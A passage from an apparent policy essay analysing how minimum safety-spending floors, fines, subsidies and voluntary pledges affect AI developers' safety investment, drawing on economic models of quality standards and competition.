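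In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a similar supply chain where several adapting companies compete with each other. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and its lack of detail on competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too, because Tsoy's developer invests before it negotiates its fee, so cutting safety leaves it with a worse product to bargain over.

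Tsoy's model still allows full crowding out. Suppose the adapting companies want 10 units of protection and the developer's work is worth 4, so they add 6. If a minimum raises the developer's contribution to 7, a regulator who looked only at the developer would see a 75% increase, but the adapting companies would add only 3 and the product would be no safer. The minimum improves safety only once it makes the developer's contribution worth more than 10.

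Tsoy also compares minimums with fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work. Fines increase safety investment at no cost to the government, but they reduce companies' profits and could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but somebody has to pay for them, and they have to go to the right company. In the example, subsidising the developer would mostly replace work by the adapting companies, so the money should go to those companies. If they do no safety work of their own, it should go to the developer.

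An advantage of a fine over a required share is that the government doesn't have to define safety research, so developers have no reason to relabel other work as safety research. But Tsoy's model covers ordinary failures such as bad legal advice, not catastrophic risk. Trout points out that a company has less reason to prevent harm if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for it. A developer can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, which may be far less than the damage.

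### Standing out from a better rival

In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) considers companies that first pay to develop a certain quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. This makes the two products more alike and threatens a price war, so the high-quality seller improves its own product to keep it different, even though it already met the standard. Ronnen adds in the abstract that the result favours standards for safety products, whose benefits reach people other than the buyer.

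Under quantity competition, companies decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mildly restrictive standard reduces total welfare in this setting. An improvement in the rival's quality also gives the leader less added reason to improve than it would under price competition. In a textbook version with two companies, when the rival's quality rises from a fifth of the leader's to half, the leader's return on a little extra quality rises by about 1 percent, compared with about 10 percent under price competition.

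Frontier developers probably compete more on quantity than on price. They book chips years ahead and can't serve more customers than those chips allow, which limits how far a price war can go. If chips became plentiful, Ronnen's result would be more relevant.

The number of companies also matters. Pezzino studies three companies that compete on quantity and finds that a standard raises average quality, contrary to earlier results for price competition among more than two companies. With three or more developers competing on price, a regulator can't assume that a standard would raise every developer's quality.

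A bigger difficulty is that these models assume buyers can see quality. Competition may therefore protect the part of High's 12 units that customers want, but not its research on future systems.

### Before the law passes

Companies can respond to a floor years before it exists. Suppose legislators are considering a floor of 8 but would drop it if every developer spent at least 5. Low would rather add 3 units voluntarily than 6 under a law, so total spending would rise from 19 to 22 without a law. Because of Low's increase, Middle, already at 5, would not have to add 3 units. If several developers were below 5, each might wait for the others to satisfy the legislators, and the law might pass.

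The 3 units might last only as long as the bill stayed alive, as the decline in the Canadian drug makers' research share suggests.

A leader can also hold back to keep the standard low. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, find that a standard makes a high-quality and a low-quality company improve their products but lowers the industry's profits, which gives the leader a reason to want a weak standard. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), a leader that can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts gets a weaker standard, and welfare falls. The paper warns against long delays between passing a law and putting its standards into effect.

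Suppose everyone expects the government to set the floor at two thirds of the highest share it sees. If High stays at 12, the floor is 8 and the three developers spend 28 units in total. If High cuts to 9 while the government is still deciding, the floor is 6 and the total is 21, only 2 more than the original 19. An evaluator who used the year before the law as the baseline would see a gain of 5, because High had already made its cut by then.

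High might instead raise its safety spending before the law passes, to show that a high share is affordable. In the race example, a floor on Low helps High, and a higher floor helps it more as long as High already meets it. Whether High holds back or spends more depends on whether it is more afraid of a faster rival or of one whose product looks just as good.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, traces this kind of behaviour to regulators that can't commit to a standard in advance. A company that expects its discoveries to determine the next rule will take that into account when deciding which discoveries to pursue. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that the company is influencing a rule for the whole industry. A government could weaken both motives by fixing the floor and its later increases before it collects the companies' figures,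 though it would then have less information when setting them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests that developers could instead use the time before a law to pledge to work safely. In the paper's model, the pledge is mutual, and only developers that break it face a penalty. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and carelessness carries a 33 to 78 percent risk of disaster, developers are tempted to be careless even though all would be better off if all were careful. In that range, pledges with penalties produce more safety than penalties alone. Below 33 percent, the pledges leave developers free to take risks that Han and colleagues consider worthwhile.

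That last judgement depends on the model's assumption that a careless developer loses its own gains in a disaster but the public is not harmed. If outsiders could be hurt, a 30 percent risk would hardly be worth taking, and leaving developers free to refuse the pledge would be much harder to defend. The result is still relevant to promises such as OpenAI's 20 percent, which carried no penalty for falling short.

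### Which assumptions fit frontier developers

Whether High raises or cuts its share depends on a few facts about the industry, and nobody has measured most of them.

| Assumption | High's likely response | What is known about frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Low takes the extra compute from capability research | Keeps its share or raises it slightly | Depends on the rule, since only some proposals protect compute for customers |
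| A small lead is very valuable | Raises its share a little more | Gan chose a value that makes developers spend half their compute on capability research |
| High can use Low's safety research | Cuts | Developers publish a good deal of safety work, but nobody knows how much of it rivals can use |
| Customers can see the difference in safety | Raises the share that improves its products | Plausible for reliability and misuse, much less so for research on future systems |
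| High's conduct influences the floor | Holds back or pushes ahead | The companies in the September accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards |

By slowing Low, a floor probably does give High more room to do safety research, but this effect is small because moving 6 percent of Low's compute barely changes the race. A floor of 25 percent would slow Low much more if the compute came from capability research, but it would also bind High.

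The spillover could be large even with a low floor, and it is the easiest of these facts to investigate before a law passes. Researchers could check how much of each developer's recent safety work uses methods that a competitor published. They could also use compute logs, if these already existed, to measure how often a developer runs a rival's method instead of building its own. A developer that borrows a lot today will probably borrow more when its rivals have to publish more.
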